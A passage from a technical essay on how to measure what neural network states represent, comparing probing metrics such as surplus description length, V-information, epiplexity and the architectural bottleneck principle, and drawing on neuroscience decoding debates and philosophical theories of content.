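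If d = 100 and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode given the noisy copy, however many labels there are. Given the raw string, a receiver who knows the general form of the rule can solve for the subset by Gaussian elimination, so the labels take at most 100 bits in total. The first 50 labels take about 23 bits given the noisy copy and 50 given the raw string. After about 213 labels, the raw string gives the shorter code, and 1,000 labels take 100 bits with it, compared with 469 with the noisy copy. However, a receiver who could use only linear decoders would need a full bit for every label given the raw string, provided the subset has at least two bits, and the noisy copy would always give the shorter code.

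Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo, on the tagging task that Voita and Titov used. The middle columns below give the online code in nats:

| Layer | Code, 461 labels | Code, 474,838 labels | Surplus description length | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | over 40,882 | over 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

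With 461 labels, the embeddings give the shortest code, and with 474,838 labels, layer 1 does. The last two columns are the measures they propose instead. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, an average loss low enough to count as solving the task, here 0.1 nats. If L(i) is the expected loss of a decoder after training on i labels, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σ_i max(0, L(i) − tolerance)

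Surplus description length counts only the loss above the tolerance, so it stops growing once the decoder reaches that tolerance. The other measure, sample complexity, is the number of labels the decoder needs to reach it. With too little data, both measures give only a lower bound, which is better than ranking the layers prematurely. With 461 labels, no layer had reached the tolerance.

The repair removes the dependence on dataset size, but the ranking now depends on the tolerance. If the loss falls steadily with more labels, Whitney and colleagues' figures imply that a tolerance of 0.8 nats would put layer 0 first again, with a surplus of about 520 nats against about 640 for layer 1. An engineer can base the tolerance on what the job requires, as in Whitney and colleagues' example of an object detector that only has to be right in 80% of frames. A researcher asking what a network represents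 has no such requirement to use. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that both measures depend on the learning algorithm.

Setting the tolerance to the lowest possible loss, the conditional entropy, would avoid having to choose one. Pimentel and Cotterell show that the surplus then grows without limit if the decoder's weights are continuous, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell interpret this surplus as the information that the data give about the weights, and more data can always give more information about real-valued weights. This agrees with the (k/2)·log₂ n term, which grows slowly but without limit.

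### Fixing the amount of data

Pimentel and Cotterell's measure for an agent that has seen only N labelled examples, d_N, makes the amount of data explicit. They call it Bayesian mutual information. The agent starts with a prior distribution over a decoder's weights, updates it by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all possible weights:

p(y|h, d_N) = ∫ p(y|h, θ)·p(θ|d_N) dθ

The agent's average loss depends on the true frequencies of states and labels, so an agent cannot gain information just by being confident. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two unrelated variables and an agent who believes they tend to match. Suppose each variable has two equally likely values and the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a match. Its loss rises from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits.

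On a plot of this agent's loss against the number of examples, the online code's length is the area under the curve, while Bayesian mutual information depends only on the curve's height at N. Bayesian mutual information can therefore distinguish states that V-information treats alike. In English, random word vectors identify words just as fastText vectors do, so both hold the same Shannon information about tags. The agent learned much more slowly from the random vectors, but it came close to the fastText result after enough examples.

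Under suitable conditions, the measure tends to V-information as N grows, where V is the set of decoders the prior allows. Unlike description length, it stays bounded. But the researcher still has to choose N or report the entire curve, and cannot tell from a curve whether the state represents the property.

### What a universal language would settle

Algorithmic information theory seems to offer a way to avoid choosing a decoder family. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The program can be in any universal language, one that can express every computation. By the invariance theorem, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* restates, changing the language makes only a limited difference:

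|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

C is at most about the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it does not depend on x. The same bound applies to K(y|h), the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels given the states. With enough labels, C becomes negligible per label, so the choice of language would hardly matter.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary decoder classes, because they are not universal. If a property depends on whether two signs differ, linear decoders need one bit per label, while a larger class needs only a fixed number of bits once. The gap grows without bound as n increases.

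Even between universal languages, C can be large compared with the differences in description length between layers. Switching languages could reverse which of two layers has the shorter description unless their lengths differ by more than 2C. ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differ by 19 kilobits in the online code, and a language with a built-in dictionary or parser could easily shift the totals by more than that.

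Programs also have unlimited time, so K has the same problem as Shannon information. If different sentences have different states, a short program can recover the sentence by running the network on every possible sentence until the states match. K(y|h) then differs from the complexity of the labels given the sentence by at most about the length of a description of the network. With enough labels, this difference also becomes negligible per label, and every layer looks the same. The theorem therefore makes the choice of language unimportant only when there are so many labels that we can learn little about the network from K. In addition, no algorithm can compute K in general.

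### Separating structure from noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* keeps the idea of searching over programs but limits their running time to T. Among the programs that assign probabilities to the data X within this time, let P* be the one that minimises the two-part code

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(X), which is meant to capture structure. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which captures what looks random to an observer with this much time. A conditional version, in which the program receives the states and predicts the labels, applies directly to decoders.

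Description length adds these two quantities, but they can vary independently. The paper shows this with cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells updated by a simple rule. It trains language models to predict a row after 48 steps. Rule 15 soon becomes predictable, so both quantities are low. Under rule 30, the cells look random and the models learn nothing, so entropy is high and epiplexity is almost zero. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that the models gradually learn, so epiplexity is high. The programs that generate the three kinds of data are about equally short.

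The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's learning curve and its final loss, much like the decoder's share of Voita and Titov's online code. The epiplexity paper describes this estimate as a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergences between the two during training. This method typically gives values several times smaller than the simple estimate, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

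Epiplexity's time limit covers both training the network and applying it, whereas V-entropy assumes that someone has already found the best decoder in V, however long the search would take. In this respect, epiplexity better reflects what a real decoder can do.

But structure in this sense doesn't have to belong to the network under study. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are an example. If a word occurs only once in the data, storing its tag in the program takes about as many bits as sending the tag directly, so the tag counts as noise. If the word occurs a thousand times, storing the tag once takes fewer bits than sending it every time, so the same arbitrary tag counts as structure. Conditional epiplexity would therefore be high for a control task with enough text. It measures how much a decoder has to contain and doesn't show whether the network's states are arranged to make decoding easy.

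The amount of structure also depends on T, and a larger T can raise or lower it. In an experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with computing power as the models learned more of the patterns. It then dropped abruptly, probably because the models had enough computing power to apply the simple rule step by step. The same cells can therefore hold a great deal of structure or very little, depending on T, and nothing in the cells determines which T is right.

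## Letting the network's own components set the limit

V-information requires someone to choose V, and epiplexity requires someone to choose T. For a hidden state, the network itself can set the limit, because its later part already takes that state as input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. Pimentel and Valvoda had also helped to argue in 2020 for using the strongest possible decoder, but that argument concluded that a perfect decoder reveals nothing about the network. The 2022 paper instead measures how much information a particular component of the network could extract. The measure is V-information, where V contains every decoder with the same architecture as the component. Two laboratories that study the same component should therefore use the same V.

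### From the output layer to the middle of the network

A language model's last step multiplies the final state by a weight matrix and turns the scores into probabilities. A linear decoder does the same, with one row of weights per tag instead of one per token. At the final layer, the principle therefore leads to the linear decoders that researchers already use.

Other components read the states in the middle of the network. BERT, GPT-2 and most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and a feed-forward block. The heads move information between tokens, and the block processes each token separately through a hidden layer of units. Take the earlier state made up of two signs, a and b (each +1 or −1). If the output layer reads it, V is linear, so the V-information about whether the signs differ is 0 bits. A feed-forward block can compute

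max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

which is 2 if the signs differ and 0 if they match. If such a block reads the state, the V-information is 1 bit. The verdict depends on where the state is in the network, much as the boiling point of water depends on the pressure around it.

### An attention head as a decoder

Pimentel and colleagues tried the principle on dependency trees, which consist of relations between words. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that read several tokens at once. Their decoder, the attentional probe, works as follows:

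1. For each pair of words i and j, it computes a score from their states, α_ij = (K h_i)ᵀ(Q h_j). The matrices K and Q reduce each state to 64 numbers, and the score is the sum of the products of matching numbers.
2. It turns word i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_k exp(α_ik). In BERT, such weights determine how much information a head takes from each word. In the decoder, they express how strongly word i points to word j. An extra state of all zeros serves as the root, so that the main verb has something to point to.
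3. It multiplies the weights along a tree's edges and divides by the sum of these products over all possible trees, which gives the tree's probability.
4. Training starts from random K and Q and adjusts them to make the correct trees more probable.

Take "the dog barked", with these weights:

| Word | the | dog | barked | root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
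| barked | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The product for the correct tree is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. The products for all nine possible trees add up to 0.440, so the correct tree has a probability of 0.76. A sentence of 15 words, the average in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible trees, but a theorem about graphs gives the sum without listing them.

To estimate the uncertainty without the states, Pimentel and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on vectors that encode only the position of each word. They estimated that the states hold 31.2 bits about an English sentence's tree, and a single attention head could extract most of them:

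| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The pattern was similar for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but it did not appear in an untrained network with BERT's architecture.

They also tried a version with K = Q, like the decoders used in earlier studies of syntax. This gives "dog" pointing to "barked" the same score as "barked" pointing to "dog", although the grammatical relation runs in only one direction. This version recovered at most about 23 bits in English. Real heads have separate K and Q matrices, and giving the decoder separate matrices too corrected an underestimate of about 5 bits.

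The percentages are rough. The total of 31.2 bits comes from a stronger decoder, the best of 50, which may have missed some of the information. V-information is also not always less than Shannon information. A head that sees only positions may predict trees worse than their true frequencies allow, which would inflate the V-entropy.

The decoder also isn't an exact copy of a head, because no head in BERT compares whole trees. In the example, the weights alone give the correct tree a probability of 0.336, which corresponds to a code length of 1.57 bits. Dividing by the sum over all trees reduces the code length to 0.39 bits, because it rules out every answer that isn't a tree. The decoder that uses only positions benefits from the same step, so some of this advantage cancels out in the subtraction.

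### Which decoder is the network's own?

Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights from BERT's trained heads directly into the tree formula and counted how many words each head attached correctly. Although a head with BERT's architecture could extract most of the syntax tree, none of the trained heads came close to doing so by itself. Several heads might extract it together, each covering some of the relations.

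The result shows that "the network's own decoder" can refer to different decoder classes:

- any component with the same architecture, whatever its weights, which is the class the principle uses;
- the trained component, with the weights it actually has;
- the whole rest of the network, from the state to the output.

Suppose a feed-forward block reads a state that again consists of the signs a and b. The network adds the block's output to the state, as transformers do, so later layers can still read a and b. For four possible networks, the table gives the number of bits each class extracts about whether the signs differ. It counts the bits in the block's own output for the trained block and in the final output for the rest of the network.

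| Trained network | Any such block | Trained block | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next block computes whether the signs differ, and the final output reports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The next block computes it, but later layers ignore it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a later block computes it, and the final output reports it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No block computes it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four networks differ in what their components learned to do, but the architectural bottleneck principle gives the same result for all of them because it measures what a component could do after retraining. Pimentel and colleagues state that their measure is only an upper limit on what a component extracts. Some information may be available to a component that never extracts it. The title of *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Richmond, 2026) refers to this distinction.

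The principle also fails the French dictionary test if researchers may retrain the components' weights. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, so retraining can store the dictionary there as easily as in any other linear decoder. A low score is more informative, because if no head of this architecture can extract a property, BERT's trained heads can't either. This inference still assumes that retraining found the best weights.

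Using the trained component excludes the dictionary, but the component outputs a list of numbers rather than a guess about the property, so someone has to decide how to interpret them. Pimentel and colleagues interpreted attention weights as the edges of a tree. A head that only links verbs to their subjects would score badly on this measure, even though it tracks part of the syntax. One could instead train another decoder on the heads' outputs, but would then have to choose a decoder class. The output layer avoids this problem because it already produces probabilities, but only if the property is the next token.

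Using the rest of the network, with its trained weights, as the decoder avoids some of this difficulty because its output is the network's actual behaviour. But a property can affect that behaviour without being stated in the output, as syntax presumably does when a model writes a grammatical sentence. Finding such effects requires experiments that change the state rather than only decode it.

Retraining the rest of the network would not help. Pimentel and colleagues divide a decoder's measured loss on test data into four parts:

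loss = H(Y|h) + limit of the class + failure of training + sampling error

The second term is what we lose by restricting the decoder to V, and the third is how far the trained decoder falls short of the best one in V. They warn that for a class as large as all of BERT, the second term would probably be small compared with the third. A difference between two layers might then show only that one decoder was easier to train.

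### Recent decoders that borrow from the network

Some newer decoders rely mostly on the model's existing weights. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) analyses one such method, V-probing, which trains only a limited number of parameters. Suppose these parameters can hold P bits and there are N yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. If the model's own weights contain nothing relevant, the predictions can carry at most P bits about the labels, and training accuracy can exceed 1/2 by at most about 0.59·√(P/N). With 10,000 bits and a million labels, the ceiling is about 56%. The paper concludes that a much higher accuracy must reflect information already in the model's weights.

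The argument works only if the task is too complex for the added parameters to solve. Telling whether a text has more than ten words, for example, takes almost no parameters in the decoder and no special knowledge in the model. Even when the argument works, it is evidence about the weights that process the state, not about the state itself. The same problem arose when a trained prefix made GPT-2 do its own decoding.

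Other decoders resemble a component without copying it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes attention decoders for Google's Gemini models. Each token's state first passes through a small feed-forward network, which gives a vector y_j. With one head, the decoder's output is then

f = Σ_j w_j (v·y_j), where w_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_k exp(q·y_k)

The decoder learns the vectors q and v, and the weights w_j determine how much each token contributes. A transformer head computes its equivalent of q from the current token's state, so it can vary from token to token, whereas the decoder uses the same q for every text. The feed-forward network in front of the decoder also adds processing that a head lacks. Such a decoder may be a good detector, but its accuracy doesn't measure what one of Gemini's heads could extract.

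A decoder that uses more of the network's structure is not necessarily more informative. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) studied a confidence score for predictive coding networks, which settle on an answer by repeatedly adjusting their internal activity. The score depends on all the layers and on these adjustments, yet it adds essentially no information beyond the ordinary output probabilities. The paper recommends checking in advance whether a new score simply rises and falls with a standard one.

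*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well attention weights and hidden states predict whether LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, has answered correctly. A decoder with two hidden layers, given the model's attention weights over the image from all 32 layers, reached an AUROC of 0.725, while a decoder trained on hidden states reached 0.956 at the best layer. A linear decoder on the final layer reached only 0.620, so the information is much less available where the output layer would use it.

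The attention weights come from trained heads, but the researchers needed their own large decoder to interpret them. The weights also show only where the heads attend, not what information they pass on. The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 therefore doesn't show that the heads fail to extract the remaining information.

### Linear decoders as stand-ins for neurons

Neuroscientists had already justified linear decoders in a similar way. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, discuss how the brain recognises an object from different angles and in different light. As a face turns, its patterns of activity in the retina trace out a curved surface in the space of all possible patterns. The surfaces for two faces do not cross, so the retina has the information to tell the faces apart, but the surfaces are tangled together like two crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat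 boundary can separate them. Later stages of the visual system untangle them, and in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest of these stages, linear decoders can identify an object's category from firing rates.

DiCarlo and Cox use linear decoders because a single neuron could do the same computation. A neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its synapses, and responds if the total passes a threshold. They concede that one could also describe recognition as a very complex decision applied directly to the retina's signals. They consider the difference largely a matter of terminology, but think that splitting the process into a transformation and a simple decision better fits the anatomy and responses of the visual system.

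Linear decodability has since become a common formal definition of untangling, according to *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* applies the same idea to image-recognition networks.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that a linear decoder is not a valid substitute for the brain's own decoding, because it can use whatever combination of signals predicts the label, whether or not the brain combines them that way. This is the problem of free weights again, since a linear decoder shows what a neuron with suitable synapses could read, and the brain may have no such neuron.

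They also give examples in which decoding disagrees with what neuroscientists know from other methods. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex, but only 65% in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction, compared with less than half in the primary visual cortex. Conversely, Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain face-sensitive areas in macaques, although recordings from single cells show that these areas strongly represent it.

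Brain scans make these errors more likely, because each measurement averages activity over a cube of tissue more than 2 millimetres wide, and no neuron receives these averages as input. Researchers can record an artificial network's states exactly, which avoids this problem but not the problem of free weights. Ritchie and colleagues propose using a psychological model to connect the decoder to behaviour. In experiments they cite, people responded faster when their brain activity pattern was further from the decoder's boundary between two categories.

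### Consumers and content

Philosophers have also proposed that a representation's reader helps to determine what it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in such theories a representation's content depends at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. In most of these theories, a thing's function is what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

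Ruth Millikan's account emphasises the users of a representation. A honeybee's dance correlates with both the location of nectar and the route the dancer flew. On her view, the dance represents the nectar's location because other bees use it to find food, and this has helped bees survive only when there was food where the dance directed them. If they follow the dance and find nothing, it has misrepresented the location. Nicholas Shea also ties content to function. He holds that content depends on which relations to the world explain how a system's internal processing achieves its tasks.

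The architectural bottleneck principle also reflects the idea that one cannot classify a state without considering what reads it. The principle can help test a philosophical account of language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a state carry information about something and that the model itself be able to exploit this information, and it suggests testing both conditions with decoders. But if a decoder does something that the model's components could not do, its success does not show that the model can exploit the information. Matching the decoder to a component helps rule this out.

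The principle gives no role to function. A head with free weights has no history and no task, so it offers no basis for saying that a state misrepresents something. The principle also doesn't help us choose between correlated properties. If a component could extract both a word's part of speech and its frequency, both count. Under a consumer-based account, we would ask which of them explains why training gave the component its present weights. That is a better question, but answering it requires much more than training a decoder.

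Consumer-based accounts also need a criterion for what counts as a consumer. Rosa Cao argues that a receiver of information must be able to get rewards from its environment by responding to signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. She concludes that single neurons have little or no access to information about the outside world, and that representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. By this standard, a single attention head seems too small to be a consumer. The rest of the network is a better candidate, but it is also the decoder class for which decoding alone reveals the least.

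In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond doubts that scientists need a definition of representation. He thinks representational language helps them use one domain as a model of another. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers understand its gears by treating them as representing the sun and moon, so they know what each part's movement should correspond to. This method works whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosophically rigorous sense. Richmond's view would let a researcher studying a neural network choose whichever decoder class gives the most useful model of how the network works, but the choice would then depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

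## Decoding without use, and use without easy decoding

Selectivity, V-information and description length are the same whether a network's later layers use the part of speech that a state carries or ignore it. If a network must use a property to represent it, passing any of these tests is not enough to show that the network represents the property.

One response is that a successful decoder is still strong evidence that a state represents a property. Neuroscientists have relied on this inference for years.

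### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues call it the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They reconstruct the argument for it roughly as follows:

1. If a decoder can tell apart the activity patterns from two experimental conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
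2. If the brain represents something in the joint activity of many neurons, some procedure can decode it, since the brain itself has to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format suited to its use.
4. Linear decoders resemble the brain's own decoding closely enough to stand in for it.
5. So if a linear decoder recovers some information, this is good evidence that the patterns represent it.

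They treat the first two premises as uncontroversial and accept the third for the sake of argument. But premise 1 is only about information, and premise 2 is that representation implies decodability, whereas the argument needs the converse. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 4, which they reject.

The usual argument for premise 4 is that linear decoders are conservative. Kamitani and Tong, who decoded the orientation of striped patterns from brain scans in 2005, warned that a nonlinear decoder's results might reflect properties of the decoder rather than of the neurons. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a decoder can be simple enough for the brain to implement and still be greedy, meaning that it will use any combination of signals that predicts the label. For example, if each state consists of 4,096 numbers, a linear decoder can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 states, unless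 the states are arranged in a special way. Testing the decoder on new data rules out this kind of memorising, but the decoder may still rely on a real correlation that the system never uses.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), which is known from other evidence to represent orientation. The columns of cells that code for orientation are about 2 millimetres wide in humans. A typical scan is too coarse to separate them, yet decoders can recover orientation from it. There are at least three competing explanations. The scan may sample the columns unevenly, V1's map of the visual field may have a large-scale bias of its own, or the decoder may be picking up activity caused by the edges of the image. So even when decoding agrees with what we already know, we can't assume that it found the information the brain uses.

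### Linking the decoder to behaviour

The inference is stronger if the decoder does better when the person does. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Williams and colleagues scanned people while they told shapes apart. Decoders could recover the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital complex, a later area, only when the person answered correctly. This suggests that only the information in the later area drives behaviour, although that area presumably computes it from information in the early areas.

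Ritchie and colleagues think that even predicting behaviour from an area's activity is not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. V1 activity can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but V1 mainly encodes simple features such as luminance and orientation. Its activity probably predicts the experience because it influences later processing, which then determines what the person reports. An area can therefore carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use it in that form.

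As an improvement, they propose predicting behaviour from the structure of the activity, using a psychological model. One such model places stimuli in a space where those that people judge to be less alike are farther apart. Sha and colleagues collected similarity ratings for images of animate and inanimate things and compared them with the similarity of the brain's responses. Where the two matched, the responses varied mainly along a gradual scale of animacy rather than falling into two sharply separate groups. A decoder trained to sort animate from inanimate things might have done well on the same responses, wrongly suggesting that they formed two such groups.

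This is better evidence than a decoder's score, because people's judgements depend on how their brains read the activity. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that such studies are enough to establish what the brain represents. The studies are also correlational, whereas researchers can change an artificial network's states directly.

### Removing a property from the states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's states to find out which ones matter for tasks such as predicting words. The method, which Harding also discusses, works like this:

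1. Train a linear decoder to predict the property.
2. Project each state onto the directions that the decoder ignores. If the decoder uses a single direction w, the new state is h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w.
3. Train a new decoder on the projected states, and repeat until linear decoders no longer succeed.
4. Run the rest of the network on the projected states and measure how its performance changes.

Removing any direction might damage the network, so they compared the results with those from a random projection of the same size. They found no correlation between how well a decoder recovers a property and how important that property is for the task. This is a problem even for a cautious version of the dictum, on which a higher score makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the network uses the property.

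Pagani and colleagues ran a removal experiment on whether a wave's frequency is low or high, a property that passes unusually strict decoding tests. They gave a small version of the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt pure waves from 2 to 250 Hz. At four internal layers, the online code for the low/high labels was a small fraction of the uniform code's length, while random labels did not compress.

They then removed the property with least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which replaces each state h with Ph + b. The matrix P and the offsets b make the covariance between the new state and the label zero while changing the states as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, zero covariance means that the average state is the same for both answers, so every linear decoder's average score is also the same for both. Because logarithmic loss is convex, no linear decoder can then do better than one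 that ignores the state, so linear V-information is exactly zero.

After the removal, the model continued the waves, and Pagani and colleagues compared the frequency of each continuation with the original. The table gives the root mean squared error in Hz:

| Where they removed the property | Error |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 137.71 |
| First internal layer | 137.55 |
| Fourth internal layer | 139.92 |
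| Output layer | 134.25 |
| All five layers | 140.11 |
| All except the first | 140.75 |

The largest increase in error from removing the property was only 3.04 Hz, about 2%, and removing it from the output layer alone reduced the error by more than that. Pagani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that removing the property is enough to impair the model.

The experiment also had little chance of finding a large effect. The unaltered model is unstable above about 25 Hz, and its error of 137.71 Hz is nearly twice the roughly 72 Hz error from always answering 126 Hz. Pagani and colleagues assume that a model with no frequency information would always produce 0 Hz, and so estimate its error at 145.06 Hz. That is only 7.35 Hz above the unaltered model's error, and the most harmful removal raises the error by 41% of that difference. In addition, removing a yes-or-no label takes away only one direction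 per layer, and the remaining directions may still specify the frequency. The property is very easy to decode, but there is only weak evidence either way about whether the model uses it.

A network may have been using a property even if removing it has no effect. Pagani and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which disabling one component led others to compensate.

### What linear decoders miss

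A removal can also fail because the network stores the property in a form that linear methods can't detect. For example, in the state made up of two signs, a and b, the property might be whether the signs differ, which the next block computes and the final output depends on. The average state is (0, 0) whether or not the signs differ, so the state's covariance with the property is already zero. LEACE would therefore leave both the state and the output unchanged. A researcher would find no linear V-information about the property and no effect from trying to remove it, and could easily conclude that the network does not use it.

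Networks could also store several items in the same direction by giving them different sizes. Suppose a state has a single coordinate, h = x₁ + 0.1·x₂, where each item is −1 or +1:

| State | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.1 | +1 | +1 |

A linear decoder can read the first item perfectly, because that item has the same sign as the state. But no single cut-off separates the two values of the second item. The linear V-information about the second item is only 0.007 bits, although the state determines that item exactly. A network could still recover it by decoding the first item, subtracting its contribution from the state, and taking the sign of the remainder.

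Linear removal would be misleading here in a different way. The second item has a small covariance with the state (0.1), and removing that covariance requires making the coordinate constant, which also destroys the first item. The network might then perform much worse even if it had used only the first item.

In other cases, a linear decoder finds the information but gives a misleading picture of how the network stores it. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear decoder with one score per day can identify all seven. But a linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle. Neither decoder would show that the network could add three days to any day of the week by rotating its state around the circle.

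These constructed examples show only that easy decoding is not necessary in principle. Real networks sometimes keep information that linear decoders can't recover. Harding notes that Ravfogel and colleagues applied repeated projections until no linear decoder could recover the property, but could still train a nonlinear decoder to do so. This does not show that the network used the remaining information. Harding also cites evidence that even highly nonlinear networks may read information linearly, so she treats linearity as a reasonable default that evidence about a particular network could overturn.

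The evidence for representation is stronger in the face-sensitive areas of macaques, where single cells represent a face's identity but decoders could not recover it from scans. Ritchie and colleagues add that the decoders readily recovered the viewing angle of the face. A researcher could have taken this success as proof that the method worked and wrongly concluded that the areas do not represent identity.

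### Harding's three criteria as tests

Harding turns each of her three criteria (information, use and possible misrepresentation) into a test that involves decoders. For information, any successful decoder will do, whatever its class.

Use is harder because it depends on how the later layers read the property, which nobody knows. Harding therefore considers a set G of decoders that are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. A researcher makes a change a to the state that meets two conditions:

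H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful decoder g in G
KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every successful stand-in g′ for any other property

The first condition is that the decoders become less certain about the property. If a decoder gave "singular" a probability of 0.99 before the change and 0.5 afterwards, the entropy of its prediction would rise from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The second condition is that predictions about other properties hardly change. The network uses the information if its performance then gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a network might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, the change should move both probabilities towards 50%. If it switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were" instead, its performance might also suffer, but this would not be evidence that it uses information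 about number.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the decoders' predictions towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone. In Harding's example of the sentence that BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical, suppose the decoders give "noun" a probability of 0.2 for "waltzes". The KL divergence from the true label is then log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits, and raising the probability to 0.8 reduces it to 0.32 bits. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

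One way to make such a change is to adjust the state in small steps that reduce the decoder's loss. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changing predictions about other properties. A simpler way is to insert the state from another sentence, but this assumes that the other state represents its sentence correctly.

The projection method that Elazar and colleagues used does not fully meet Harding's conditions. It blocks only linear decoders, and it may disturb other properties. If later layers extract another property using the direction (0.8, 0.6), removing the direction (1, 0) deletes the first coordinate's contribution. The method also makes linear decoders as uncertain as possible, when a smaller increase in uncertainty would be enough. Harding still thinks the method gives a rough indication of use.

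The tighter decoding tests help in choosing G, the set of allowed decoders. Harding suggests that these decoders might have to be linear, or no larger than they need to be to succeed. On her reading, control tasks and description length help to exclude decoders that memorise, assuming that the network's later layers do not work by memorising. This assumption is questionable for parts of speech, because a network could store each word's usual tag separately.

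G can also be too small. If it contains only linear decoders, none of them can tell whether two signs differ. The first condition then has no successful decoder to apply to, so every change to the state satisfies it, including no change at all. A decoder-based test for use therefore still depends on the choice of decoder class.

Harding calls the three criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition, and says that the thresholds depend on what one wants to explain. If two properties are so closely correlated that no change can affect one without the other, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

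### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and function

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the evidence differently. They define three quantities in terms of Shannon information, here with Y for the property, h for the state and N for other features of the input:

sensitivity = I(Y; h) / H(Y)
specificity = I(Y; h) / H(h)
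invariance = 1 − I(N; h | Y) / H(h | Y)

A state is sensitive to a property if one can infer the property from the state. It is specific if the property explains most of the variation in the state, and invariant if inputs with the same value of the property produce the same state even when their other features differ.

In the toy language with four equally common word classes, the two-coordinate state has a sensitivity of 1 to whether a word is a modifier. But its specificity is only 1/2, because only 1 of its 2 bits is about modifiers. Its invariance to the exact word class is 0, since adjectives and adverbs have different states even though both are modifiers. A decoder trained to detect modifiers measures only sensitivity.

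For a language model, the difference can be much larger. If a corpus has 252,284 tokens and each has its own state, the states have an entropy of 17.9 bits. A property with 17 possible values accounts for at most 4.1 of those bits, so its specificity is at most 23%, and a larger corpus would lower this limit further.

Pohl and colleagues also condition sensitivity on other features:

conditional sensitivity = I(Y; h | N) / H(Y | N)

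In their example, an experiment tests whether a brain response represents the ripeness of apples. The response depends only on colour, half the apples are ripe, and red coincides with ripe and green with unripe in 90% of cases. The response then has a sensitivity of 0.53 to ripeness. But among apples of the same colour, it carries no information about ripeness, so its conditional sensitivity is 0. Conditional probing applies the same idea to limited decoders. Both methods can show that an apparent sensitivity to one property is due to another, but only if the researcher thinks of the other property and measures it.

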